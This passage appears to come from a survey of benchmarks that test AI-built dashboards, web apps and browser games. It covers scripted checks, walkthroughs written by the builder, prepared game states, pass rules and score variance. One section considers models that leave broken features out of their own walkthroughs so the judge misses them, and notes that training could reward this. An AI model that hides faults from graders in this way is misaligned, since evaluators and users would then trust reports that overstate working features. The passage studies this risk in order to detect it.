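The dashboard shows total sales, the average order value, a bar for each month and a list of orders. A menu filters all four views by region. Without a filter, the total is 250 and the average is 62.50. When the tester selects South, the total should change to 70, the average to 35 and the bars to 50 and 20, and the list should contain two orders. If the total stays at 250, it is not linked to the menu. If the average is 17.50, the app has divided the South's sales by all four orders.

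A grader would not notice either fault in a screenshot without knowing the right answers. The benchmark's maker should therefore supply a small dataset, compute the expected values in advance, and compare every view with them after each filter change.

The grader can also read a chart's numbers directly instead of estimating them from the picture. *Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) had models explore 180 existing dashboards and rebuild them with Plotly and Dash, two Python libraries for charts and data apps. Annotators wrote test actions for each dashboard, such as choosing an option from a menu. An agent performs each action on both the original and the copy, and a program compares the data, chart type, text and style that the two pages store for each chart.

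The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 79.4 out of 100 overall and 64.2 on the dashboards with the most complex interactions. But comparing stored chart contents accounts for only 20% of the score, and judge models determine 70%. The method also needs an original dashboard to compare with. A benchmark based on feature lists doesn't have one, but it can use expected values computed from supplied data instead.

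### A walkthrough written by the builder

*DashArena* has the model that built a dashboard show how to use it:

1. The team collected popular dashboards from Tableau Public, a site where people share interactive charts, along with their data.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each dashboard into a request that describes the user's situation, the questions to answer and the interactions wanted. It did not prescribe charts or a layout. This produced 234 tasks.
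3. The model under test receives the request and a description of the data fields, and writes the dashboard as a single HTML file.
4. In the same conversation, it writes a walkthrough of its dashboard. Each step specifies an action, its target, its purpose and the change it should cause.
5. A program performs these steps in a browser. It records errors and notes which charts, controls and texts change.
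6. A judge model compares two anonymous dashboards for the same task, using the screenshots, the walkthroughs and the records of what happened.

The model must use ECharts, a common chart library, and give every control a test name. The model chooses these names itself, so they reveal nothing about the required features, unlike the test hooks in FrontendBench.

To turn the comparisons into a ranking, the team fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength θᵢ. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

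1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The published score is 1000 + 400θ, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons.

The judge is a small open-weight model that the team trained on 255 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6. On 99 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 79.8% of the time. Without the walkthroughs and the records of their replay, agreement fell to 71.7%, a difference of eight pairs. Fixed rules that compared only how well the dashboards loaded and responded agreed with the majority 42.4% of the time. Much of the judge's remaining disagreement was on pairs that split the annotators two to one. It matched 66.0% of those verdicts, compared with 92.3% of the unanimous ones.

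GPT-5.5 ranked first among seven models on the 120 tasks kept out of the judge's training. Its confidence interval overlapped that of the original human-made dashboards, which were also in the top three. The overlap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 has caught up with human designers, because the designers had never seen the requests. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the walkthroughs for the human-made dashboards, and the team did not replay those walkthroughs on Tableau.

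The ranking is also a poor guide to whether the dashboards work. GLM-5.2 ranked in the top three with GPT-5.5 and the human designers, but only 74.2% of its dashboards loaded without faults, and 54.2% also completed their walkthroughs. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 85.8% and 73.3%. DashArena reports these failures separately from its ranking, whereas a feature-list benchmark would have to count them directly.

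### What a walkthrough can leave out

A walkthrough mainly helps by preventing false failures when a browser agent can't find a feature, because the model that built the dashboard can specify where everything is. Rerunning the same steps also takes few resources. If they fail because they point to the wrong control, the error comes from the model that wrote them.

Because the model chooses what to show in its walkthrough, it can leave out a broken date filter. The *DashArena* team tells the judge to mark down walkthroughs that avoid promised views, and it also checked 100 dashboards for signs of hiding. On average, the walkthroughs used 80.8% of the controls on each page, and 96 of them visited every page. When the team operated the skipped controls, they changed other charts or text in 86.0% of cases, compared with 90.1% for the controls that the models had shown. The difference is small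 relative to the margins of error, so there is no clear sign that models hid broken features.

This is reassuring about current models, but they had little incentive to hide anything. Training models on such a benchmark would reward walkthroughs that leave out weak features, perhaps without the developers intending it. The check also shows only that other parts of the dashboard changed, not that they changed correctly.

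The team examined 30 dashboards that had loaded and completed their walkthroughs without errors, and found defects in 21. In seven of those, the main fault was in how the dashboard calculated or connected its data. In one kind of error, the dashboard treated a group that the filter had removed as zero and then reported a false value. The judge receives the names of the data fields but not the full data, so it can rarely catch such mistakes.

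A feature-list benchmark can keep the benefit and answer most of the objection if the model writes steps for every listed feature and the benchmark's maker supplies the data and expected values. In the sales example, the model's steps show where the region menu is, and the grader selects South and checks for 70. A feature without steps either fails or goes to a browser agent for a second check. The grader can read the chart values from ECharts, as the DashArena team did when it tested the skipped controls.

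### Why games are harder

A game updates its world many times a second, and each update is called a tick. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of 72 programming tasks in the Godot game engine, checks the game's internal state at individual ticks because a check made only at the end of a run can miss earlier errors. For example, a character might pass through a wall and finish on a square where it is allowed to stand.

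Chance makes test results for games hard to repeat, because a tester who reruns a failed check may get different cards or enemies. Many browser games draw everything on a canvas, which leaves no page elements to inspect. I-WebGenBench's probe can't read some charts for the same reason. Games may also have rules that apply only late in play, so an agent must play well enough to get there.

Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this last problem matters in *GameGen-Verifier*. Three experts played 100 generated browser games and marked which requirements each one met. An agent that played the games and judged every requirement agreed with the experts only 58.8% of the time. When it passed a requirement, it was nearly always right, but it passed fewer than half of the requirements that the experts had found working.

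The team's own method skips most of the play by reducing each requirement to a starting state, a short action and an expected result. An agent reads the game's code, sets the variables that create the starting state, performs the action and checks the result. To test a boss fight, for instance, it puts the player in the arena with the boss already there. Agreement with the experts rose to 92.2%, and the average time per game fell from about two hours to seven minutes. The remaining errors were false passes. Some probably occurred because the method tests only selected moments and can overlook a broken rule.

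### Usable games and excellent games

*WebGameBench* also uses prepared states, but only where ordinary play is not enough. Its team took game ideas from public game sites and user requests, and removed brands, accounts and online services. A language model expanded each idea into a specification of the controls, objects, rules, scoring, feedback and ending. The team then froze the specification, which is used both to build the game and to judge it.

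The team also split each of the 111 specifications into *functional points*, single facts that an observer can confirm. They cover three aspects of a game:

- *Behaviour* covers what the player can do. One example is "Pressing the left arrow moves the player left".
- *Space* covers positions, boards, clickable areas and collisions.
- *State* covers scores, phases, random events, endings and other things that change over time.

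The games have between 19 and 80 points each, with a mean of 36.2. The team used these points to choose a varied set of games, not to compute the score.

The evaluator is GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, which controls a browser for up to two hours per game. It plays briefly, then works out checks from the specification and performs them with the mouse and keyboard. It may read the source code to explain a fault, but not to prove that a feature works. On a drawn board, it must confirm that a click takes effect where the player sees it. In an UNO-style game, for example, a decorative layer blocked clicks on the visible draw pile.

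For rare situations, the evaluator may change the game's state through code. It must then confirm that the change has worked and perform the last step as a player would. If it can't create the situation, it records this instead of treating the feature as broken. At the end, it gives the game one of three labels:

- EXCELLENT if the game meets its main requirements completely and reliably.
- USABLE if the main path is playable but less important parts have defects.
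- UNUSABLE if the player can't open the game or complete its core loop.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results of the 14 configurations. Of its 104 games with a valid label, 21 were excellent, 59 were usable and 24 were unusable. The published usable rate of 76.9% includes the excellent games, which make up 20.2% of the total. The gap between the two rates is plausible because a long specification offers many chances for a small fault. If a model got each of 36 points right 96% of the time, independently of the others, only about 23% of its games would have no faults.

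The evaluator's strictness also lowers the excellent rate. Five people reviewed 43 games, with two independent tests of each. The evaluator agreed with them 85.0% of the time on whether a game was usable at all, but only 50.0% of the time on the exact label. It rated 12 games usable that the reviewers had rated excellent. The reviewers looked mainly at whether a game could be started, played and finished, which probably made them more lenient. The 76.9% usable rate is therefore more reliable than the 20.2% excellent rate.

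Results were much worse at higher difficulty levels, which the team had assigned from the specifications before any model built a game. Across all configurations, about 75% of games at the two easiest levels were usable, compared with 52.1% at the third level and 12.6% at the hardest. The hardest level has only seven games, which combine many screens with complex rules or several players.

### Replaying a game in its engine

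DashArena took the idea of a walkthrough written by the builder from work on games. In *GameCraft-Bench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to make 140 games in Godot, a game engine that handles drawing, physics and player input. Along with each game, the agent submits recordings of timed key presses and mouse actions that demonstrate it. The verifier replays each recording in a fresh copy of the game and saves a video. A judge model then scores still images from the video against a rubric that the agent has never seen.

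The table gives the scores of the three best agents out of 100, with the weight of each category in the overall score.

| Category | Weight | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core mechanics | 15% | 55.34 | 54.36 | 39.76 |
| Content depth | 35% | 39.48 | 38.61 | 28.07 |
| Functional visuals | 15% | 42.78 | 41.84 | 33.66 |
| Art and presentation | 35% | 36.86 | 32.94 | 27.99 |
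| Overall | | 41.46 | 39.49 | 30.65 |

Core mechanics are the rules and the game's responses to the player. Content depth covers variety, progression and later stages. All three agents did better on mechanics than on content depth, which suggests that they can build a recognizable core but struggle to turn it into a complete game. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 97 browser games. Mechanics count for only 15% of the overall score in GameCraft-Bench, so the mechanics row is a better measure of functional correctness than the total.

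The judge receives no sound and only two images per second, so it can miss a brief response. A recording may also fail when replayed in a game with random events, because the same key presses can meet a different situation. A game without a valid recording scores zero, however well it plays. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often failed to submit valid recordings, so its overall score of 2.15 is weak evidence of the quality of its games.

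### Following a long design document

Game studios often work from long design documents in which some rules depend on others. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully agents follow 100 such documents, written by AI agents. The team, led by researchers at the game company KRAFTON, converted each document into a fixed contract with an average of 69 required outcomes and 32 constraints that must always hold. Each contract also records which rules create the conditions that other rules need.

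The grader scores each game by reading its source code, judging replays that the builder supplies, and having a program play it. An agent writes this program for each game. The program chooses each input based on the game's current state, so unlike a fixed recording, it can react to chance and timing. It first plays normally, then starts from prepared states to test rules it didn't reach. In a comparison with equal budgets, a second round of normal play raised the share of rules with a clear verdict from 40.5% to 41.0%, while prepared states raised it to 48.5%.

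Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.0 out of 100, although 98.7% of its builds compiled and ran. The score is the unweighted average of the three methods, and the model scored about 87 for source code, 64 for replays and 80 for play. Reading the code therefore raises the total. Across the benchmark, however, only 76.8% of the rules that received full marks for their code passed in play. Some of the others may work but have scored zero because the program never reached them.

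One design document requires a submarine's hull value to drop to zero as soon as its oxygen runs out. The first version that GPT-5.6 Sol built showed the drowned-crew screen, but the hull stayed at 100. A judge looking at the screen would probably have passed it, but the program that played the game could read the hull value and catch the fault.

### Working code and preferred games

Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, compared code tests with players' preferences. Four models built browser games, most of them in 3D, to 108 detailed specifications, starting from an empty folder. An agent set the checklist for each task before seeing any game, and other agents then wrote tests to fit each finished game's code. Separately, people played two games for the same task, without knowing which models had built them, and voted for the better one. A model's preference score is the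 percentage of comparisons it is expected to win against an average opponent.

| Model | Score on code tests | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are nearly tied on the code tests, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. The team attributes the preference partly to how the models tested their work. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and unit tests, which never display the game. Both GPT models spent about 90% of theirs on full builds and browser tests.

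The code tests never look at the screen, so an attack can pass even if the camera hides the enemy or the player can't tell that the attack has landed. Some of the votes against Kimi K3 may therefore reflect features that worked in the code but not for the player, rather than indifference to functional correctness. The team calls its findings preliminary, and the results table has no vote counts or margins of error. Both GPT models ran in the Codex harness, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each ran in a different one. Still, with a gap this large, it is unsafe to use code tests alone to predict which game people will prefer.

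### Checks for a falling-block game

Suppose a feature list asks for a falling-block game. The board has 10 columns and 20 rows. Seven shapes of four squares each fall in random order, and a preview shows the next one. The arrow keys move and turn the piece, and the space bar drops it. At level 1, a piece falls one row per second. Full rows vanish, and the player scores 100 points for a single row and 800 for four at once. The level rises after every 10 cleared rows, and the pieces fall faster. The game ends when a new piece has no room, and the player can restart it.

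| Check | Starting state | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | New game | Press the left arrow once, then ten more times | The piece moves one column, then continues to the wall and stops there |
| Turning | New game, any piece except the square | Press the up arrow four times | The piece makes a quarter turn each time and ends as it began |
| Speed | New game with the game clock paused | Advance the clock by five seconds | The piece is five rows lower |
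| Preview | Fixed random seed | Drop ten pieces and note each preview | Each new piece matches the preview before it |
| All shapes | Ten different fixed seeds | Drop seven pieces with each seed | All seven shapes appear among the 70 pieces |
| One row | Prepared board: bottom row full except for the last column, upright straight piece falling | Drop the piece into the gap | The row vanishes, the squares above it move down, and the score rises by 100 |
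| Four rows | Prepared board: bottom four rows full except for the last column, upright straight piece falling | Drop the piece into the gap | All four rows vanish together, and the score rises by 800 |
| Level | Prepared game: level 1, nine rows cleared, one gap in the bottom row | Fill the gap | The level changes to 2, and the next piece falls faster |
| Ending | Prepared board: the stack almost reaches the top in the middle | Drop a piece on the stack | The game ends, and the arrow keys move nothing; restarting gives an empty board and a score of zero |

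The four-row check shows why some states need preparation. A player would have to fill nine columns to a height of four without gaps, which takes at least nine pieces. The player would then have to wait for a straight piece, which takes another seven pieces on average if all shapes are equally likely. Few agents play that well, so a failure would more likely come from the agent's play than from a fault in the game.

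A *random seed* is a number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. Reusing a seed in the same game gives the same pieces, so the tester can repeat a failed check exactly. However, a correct game can still fail by chance. If each shape is equally likely every time, at least one shape will be missing from the first 20 pieces in about 30% of correct games. After 70 pieces, the chance is only about one in 7,000, so the check uses 70. The same seed also produces different pieces in two models' games because their code differs, so key presses that clear a row in one game will rarely work in another.

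The maker still needs a way to set the seed, the clock and the board. The simplest way is to require these controls in the prompt, although this makes the request less natural, as the prescribed names in FrontendBench do. Alternatively, the maker can let an agent read each game's code and change its variables, as Jia and colleagues do, but this can produce false failures. For example, the agent might set the number of cleared rows to nine in a game that uses a separate countdown to the next level. Clearing one more row then doesn't raise the level, even though the game is correct.

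For this reason, the tester should change only the starting state, confirm on the screen that the change worked, and perform the final action with the keyboard. The *WebGameBench* evaluator did this on a similar game, preparing states for clearing one row, clearing four rows, a blocked new piece, and a score just below the next level. The rows cleared correctly, but the level did not rise when the score reached its target. A tester would probably have missed this fault in a short round of ordinary play.

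## Turning passed checks into a score

Two pass rules can give the same apps very different scores. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of front-end coding agents, scores each app by task and as a whole. Five models averaged a task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their apps counted as successful.

### Counting checks or counting workflows

The simplest pass rule is the share of checks passed:

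score = passed checks ÷ all checks.

App-Bench has 151 points. Every working feature earns credit, but a feature's weight depends on how finely AfterQuery, the benchmark's maker, divided it. On the financial dashboard, registering, logging in and logging out earn three separate points. If AfterQuery had merged them into one, the same apps would have received different scores.

Vibe Code Bench originally used a rule with two stages. A workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps succeeded, and the app's accuracy was the share of its workflows that passed:

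- workflow passes if passed substeps ÷ all substeps ≥ 0.9;
- app accuracy = passed workflows ÷ all workflows;
- benchmark score = average accuracy over the 50 test apps.

Tran and colleagues chose a 90% threshold to allow minor errors while still requiring a nearly complete workflow. They scored whole workflows because pooling substeps can hide a serious fault. If the checkout fails, its workflow fails, no matter how many unrelated substeps succeed.

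As the Zeeter workflows showed, the number of substeps a workflow can fail and still pass depends on its length. It is zero for workflows with fewer than ten substeps, one for those with 10 to 19, and two for those with 20. The rule also gives every substep equal weight, so a missing success message counts as much as a post that never appears.

Averaging over apps gives each app the same weight, so a workflow in an app with six workflows counts almost four times as much as one in an app with 23. App-Bench pools its points instead, so the hospital dashboard, with 33 points, counts 1.5 times as much as the legal assistant, with 22.

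Consider an app with five workflows of ten substeps each. The workflows pass 10, 9, 9, 8 and 5 substeps.

| Pass rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of substeps passed | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Share of workflows with at least 90% of substeps passed | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Share of workflows with every substep passed | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Every workflow must pass | Not all pass | 0 |

All four scores describe the same app. If the workflow with five passed substeps is the checkout of an online shop, nobody can buy anything, and 82% is far too high. If it is an optional export to a spreadsheet, zero is too low. The rules in the table score both cases the same because none of them accounts for how important a workflow is. WebGameBench's three labels do account for importance, since a game with minor defects still counts as usable if its main path is playable.

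### How strictness spreads models apart

The pass rule also determines which models a benchmark can tell apart. Suppose an app has ten workflows of ten substeps each, and every substep works independently with the same probability.

| Substeps that work | Workflows with at least 9 of 10 | Workflows with 10 of 10 | Apps with no fault at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 91% | 60% | 0.6% |
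| 98% | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 99.9% | 95% | 61% |

Real failures often share a cause, so these percentages are only a guide, but they show why one rule can't suit every generation of models. The two weaker models in the table both score close to zero under the strictest rule, while the two stronger ones both score close to 100% under the 90% rule, although one produces almost five times as many faultless apps as the other. Comparing strong models therefore requires a strict rule, and a benchmark that also tracks weak models should report the share of checks passed as well.

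### When the lowest score decides

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores that MiniAppBench's agent gives an app for meeting the user's goal, for its structure and for its behaviour in use, the app passes if

min(S₁, S₂, S₃) > 0.8.

The app with the disappearing apple scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and it fails because the lowest score decides the result. An average would let strong scores make up for a weak one. An app with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75 averages 0.88 but fails under this rule.

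The structure score covers code organization and accessibility standards as well as the presence of required elements, so an app that works perfectly can fail because of how the model wrote it. The MiniAppBench pass rate is therefore stricter than a measure of functional correctness. Users can also change the 0.8 threshold in the software.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the five best models in *MiniAppBench* passed.

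| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.46 | 69.77 | 43.08 | 18.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.14 | 59.09 | 41.18 | 22.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.00 | 74.71 | 21.37 | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.52 | 61.98 | 20.83 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.36 | 68.22 | 14.86 | 1.79 |

GPT-5.1 did best on the easy tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points on the easy tasks but trailed it by more than 20 on both other difficulty levels. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Results also varied by subject, with the average model passing 33% of tasks about everyday life and 32% of visualizations, but only 15% of games and 12% of science tasks.

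### Every test plan must pass

ViBench, from Replit and Georgian, uses the strictest rule. Its main score, Pass@1, is the share of results that are fully correct on the first try. Zhong and colleagues tested nine models on tasks from 15 apps in different fields. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.2 scored 42%, while no open-weight model scored above 12%.

The models also added features to existing apps. This was easier than building from nothing when they started from a stable reference version. When they extended apps they had built themselves, seven of the nine did worse and many more of the results failed completely, evidently because early faults make later work harder.

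Vaezipoor reports that by May 2026, on a larger set of 24 apps, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks that start from scratch and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which also covered added features. The pass rule may also differ, since counting the fully correct apps after one attempt at each of the 24 could give 87.5% or 91.7%, but not 87.8%.

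Replit then built a harder test from the situation in which models had struggled. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), the model builds 17 full-stack web products that imitate widely used software, each through a series of feature requests. There are 241 requests, or about 14 per product. Only after the product is finished does a browser agent run its test plans, which average 32 per product and total 544. A build passes only if all of its product's plans pass.

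ViBench 2.0 grades the build at the end, whereas Web-Bench ends the project when the model fails the same step twice. ViBench 2.0 therefore does not penalize a fault that the model repairs while working on a later request. But a feature that worked after the third request and broke during the tenth makes the whole build fail, as it would for the product's owner.

Catasta tested nine models. The three strongest pass up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds are fully working products. No open-weight model delivered a single one. If each of 32 plans passed with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass would be

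0.98³² ≈ 0.52.

If 98% and 65% belong to the same model, it did somewhat better than this estimate. Failures clustering in the same builds would explain the difference, because more builds would then have no faults. The evidence for clustering is weak, though, because a pass rate of 98.4% also rounds to 98% and would give about 0.60, and products with fewer than 32 plans are easier to get completely right.

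The same two figures also give the average number of failed plans in each failed build. A model that misses 2% of plans fails 0.64 of the 32 plans per build on average. If 35% of its builds fail, each failed build has an average of about 0.64 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.8 failed plans. Most failed builds would then be nearly finished, with one or two faults. Whether the owner could launch such a product depends on the fault, which the score leaves out.

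Catasta calls this difference a reliability gap and finds that it is shrinking quickly. On the products that Replit has made public, one model family went from 3% fully working builds to 53% within three releases, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The strict rule makes this progress look especially steep. If the 32 plans were independent, 3% would correspond to passing about 90% of plans and 53% to about 98%, so a benchmark that counted plans would have shown an improvement of about eight points instead of 50. Both figures are accurate, but the larger one better reflects what matters to someone who needs the whole product to work.

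### Replit's own use of the benchmark

Replit uses ViBench 2.0 to select the models for its platform, and it used the first ViBench in a similar way. Vaezipoor reports that the company ran the first version about ten times a week as a gate for its production system. *Partial Routing* (2026), a paper about dividing work between models, adds that Replit combined the benchmark with online A/B tests, which compare two versions of the service on real users.

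This gives Replit a good reason to keep the benchmark accurate, because a misleading one would lead it to choose the wrong models. But frequent use also makes a benchmark less reliable. If a team tries many changes to its agent and keeps those that raise the score, some will help only with the benchmark's apps. Replit has published eight of the 17 products, along with the harness and grader, and held out the other nine. This stops other developers from training on the hidden products, but Replit still sees how every change does on them. The A/B tests help guard against this because real users make requests that are not in the benchmark.

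### Scores relative to other models

Liu and colleagues score WebCraftBench apps for appearance, usability and how well they match the request. They split the match into functions, content and visual requirements, and the raw score for each part is the percentage of its criteria that the app meets. Judge models score appearance and usability out of 100.

The team then converts each raw score into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a model lies above or below the average of all tested models:

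z = (x − μ) ÷ σ.

The z-score for each component is the model's average raw score minus the mean across the 17 models, divided by the standard deviation across those models. The overall score is a weighted average of the z-scores, with weights of 1/3 for appearance, 1/3 for usability, and 1/9 for each part of the match with the request.

Standardizing keeps a component with widely spread scores from dominating the total, and it cancels out a particular judge's leniency. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge raised the average usability score for the same apps from 60.1 to 75.7.

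| Model | Overall rank | Functions | Appearance | Usability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | +1.09 | +1.43 | +1.76 | +1.33 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2 | +0.61 | +2.24 | +0.85 | +1.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | +1.01 | +0.79 | +1.09 | +0.97 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | +1.14 | +0.59 | +1.03 | +0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | +1.41 | +0.16 | +0.85 | +0.76 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 17 | −2.37 | −0.32 | −1.44 | −1.42 |

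No model leads on every component. GPT-5.6-Sol is second overall, mainly because its apps are attractive, but seventh on functions. Claude Opus 4.8 is first on functions but sixth overall. The functions score is therefore a better guide than the overall score to which model implements a feature list most completely, although some functional faults also lower the usability score.

The z-scores also don't show how close the models are. Opus 4.8 met 97.6% of the functional criteria and GPT-5.6-Sol met 95.4%. These figures and their z-scores imply a mean of about 93.7% and a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. So the best functional z-score, +1.41, corresponds to a pass rate less than four points above the mean.

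A model's z-score can change even if the model and its apps stay the same. GPT-5.6-Sol leads Kimi K3 by 0.11 in the original results, but removing MiniMax-M3 and recalculating the published scores for the other 16 models leaves the two practically tied and puts Kimi K3 ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. MiniMax-M3 did so badly at matching the requests that it inflated the standard deviations for functions, content and visual requirements, which made differences between the other models on those components count for less. Kimi K3 is strong on those components, so it gains when MiniMax-M3 is removed.

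Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different groups of models are not directly comparable, and suggest fixing the reference means and standard deviations in future versions. This would make the scores comparable as long as the judge and tasks also stayed the same. Publishing the raw percentages, as the team does, is simpler and gives the reader more information.

### Vibe Code Bench in March 2026

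Tran and colleagues tested 16 models on the 50 test apps with the 90% rule. The table gives the average percentage of workflows passed per app.

| Model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.77 | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.57 | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.50 | 5.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 53.50 | 4.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.48 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.91 | 4.58 |
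| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.03 | 4.34 |
| GLM-5 | 23.36 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.20 | 3.95 |
| Kimi-K2.5 Thinking | 17.54 | 3.26 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus Thinking | 15.74 | 3.18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.85 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.17 | 3.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 Thinking | 11.39 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 5.11 | 2.13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The standard error is s ÷ √50, where s is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the 50 apps. It measures how much the average would probably change with a different set of similar apps. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52.5% to 71%, which includes the scores of the next three models. All the models built the same apps, so comparing their scores app by app could separate them more precisely than these intervals. The drop of almost 14 points between the fifth and sixth models is much stronger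 evidence of a real difference than the order of the first five.

Apps for a single person's own use were the easiest, averaging 43% across all models. Products for a lone founder averaged 30% and company tools 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 instead did best on the founders' products (63%). It scored 57% on the personal apps, where GPT-5.3-Codex reached 77%.

The gaps between models were also much wider on Vibe Code Bench than on the older SWE-bench. MiniMax M2.5 was 42.7 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on Vibe Code Bench and 2.8 points behind on SWE-bench. The gaps probably differ mostly because building a whole app is a different and longer task than fixing a bug.

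### Many zeros and some perfect apps

GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 62%, but its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 33 points between apps, so few of them scored close to the average. Tran and colleagues found that scores often cluster near zero and near 100%, especially for the best models. Among apps from the five best models, 12.8% scored zero and 8.8% scored 100%. Among apps from the five weakest, 73.2% scored zero. Of the weak models' apps, 14% failed to start and another 59% started but passed no workflow.

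This is probably partly because features depend on each other. If an app's signup is broken, every workflow that needs a new account fails at the start, so one bug can reduce the app's score to zero.

Tran and colleagues conclude that better models score higher mainly because fewer of their apps score zero. The published figures support this only in part. Among apps that scored above zero, the top five models still average about 64% and the bottom five about 35%. The gap between the two GPT-5.2 models is an even clearer example. GPT-5.2 had nine zeros and six perfect apps, while GPT-5.2-Codex had 14 zeros and one perfect app. The five extra zeros account for only about five to seven points of the 15.6-point gap, and the rest comes from apps that worked to some degree.

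An average score of 50% could mean that half the apps work perfectly and the rest fail completely, or that every app is half broken. A user would much prefer the first, since a failed app is easy to spot and rebuild. A benchmark should therefore publish the distribution of app scores, or at least the shares of apps that score 0% and 100%.

### Why workflows failed

For apps that started, the team sorted the failed workflows into six types.

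| Type of failure | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | The model did not build something in the specification |
| Accounts and roles | 20.4% | Signup or login does not work, or a user can't get the right role |
| Blocked action | 14.8% | The app refuses something that it should allow |
| Display and navigation | 6.0% | An element does not appear, or the tester can't move between pages |
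| Data and server logic | 1.9% | The app saves wrong data or mishandles an operation |
| Other | 10.2% | Anything else |

The most common cause of blocked actions was badly configured row-level security, the database rules that control which records each user may read or change. If the rules are too strict, a user may be unable to save a new post even though the page and the database both exist.

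The models failed in different ways. Missing features made up 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. Problems with accounts and roles made up 32.3% of failures for Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and 30.3% for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with 20.4% overall.

These are shares of failed workflows, not separate bugs. A broken login can count once for every workflow in an app, while a missing export button counts only in the workflow that uses it. Early failures may also hide later ones. A tester who can't log in can't check whether the app calculates an invoice correctly, so 1.9% probably understates how often the server logic is wrong.

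### Rebuilding and regrading

A score can change when the model builds the app again or when the grader tests the same app again. Tran and colleagues measured both effects on six specifications and three models. To measure the effect of rebuilding, they had each model build every app five times, and the grader tested each build once. To measure the effect of regrading, they kept one build of each app from each model and had the grader test it five times. Each half of the experiment had 90 gradings.

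| Model | Rebuilt apps: average score | Standard error | Regraded apps: average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.38% | 3.47 | 37.61% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.63% | 3.95 | 51.25% | 1.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.65% | 5.00 | 45.71% | 3.00 |

The team attributes 92.5% of the variance to building for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shares are too high because the grader tested each new build, so the scores of the rebuilt apps include grading noise that the calculation counts twice. Subtracting it leaves about 92%, 91% and 64%. Building is still the larger source of variation for all three models, but grading accounts for more than a third of the variance for Sonnet 4.6.

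In the Gemini row, the apps that the team kept for regrading averaged 37.61%, while the rebuilt ones averaged 19.38%, so the kept builds were apparently much better than Gemini usually produces. The grader scored them consistently, with a standard error of only one point, but regrading the same builds could not reveal that they were unusually good. A benchmark with money for extra runs should spend most of it on new builds.

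The experiment is also useful for judging the March ranking. If the standard errors come from five runs over the six apps, as their size suggests, the score from a single run varies by about 8 to 11 points. Averaging over 50 similar apps instead of six would reduce that variation to roughly three or four points. GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.2 points, so a second run could easily have reversed their order. Tran and colleagues likewise advise caution only about near ties.

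*JoyFrontBench* found that success on a single app is even less predictable. Five models each attempted to build the apps for 70 problems three times. In 48.6% of the model-problem pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Even if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, only 75% of pairs would be expected to have mixed results. For a large share of the tasks, a single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can build the app.

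### The leaderboard in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the Vals AI leaderboard listed 53 models. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88%, Gemini 4 Neon with 80.23% and GPT-6.2 Sol with 79.48%. The top eight models were within six points of each other. If scores still vary between apps about as much as they did in March, each model's score has a standard error of around four points, so the order within this group is uncertain.

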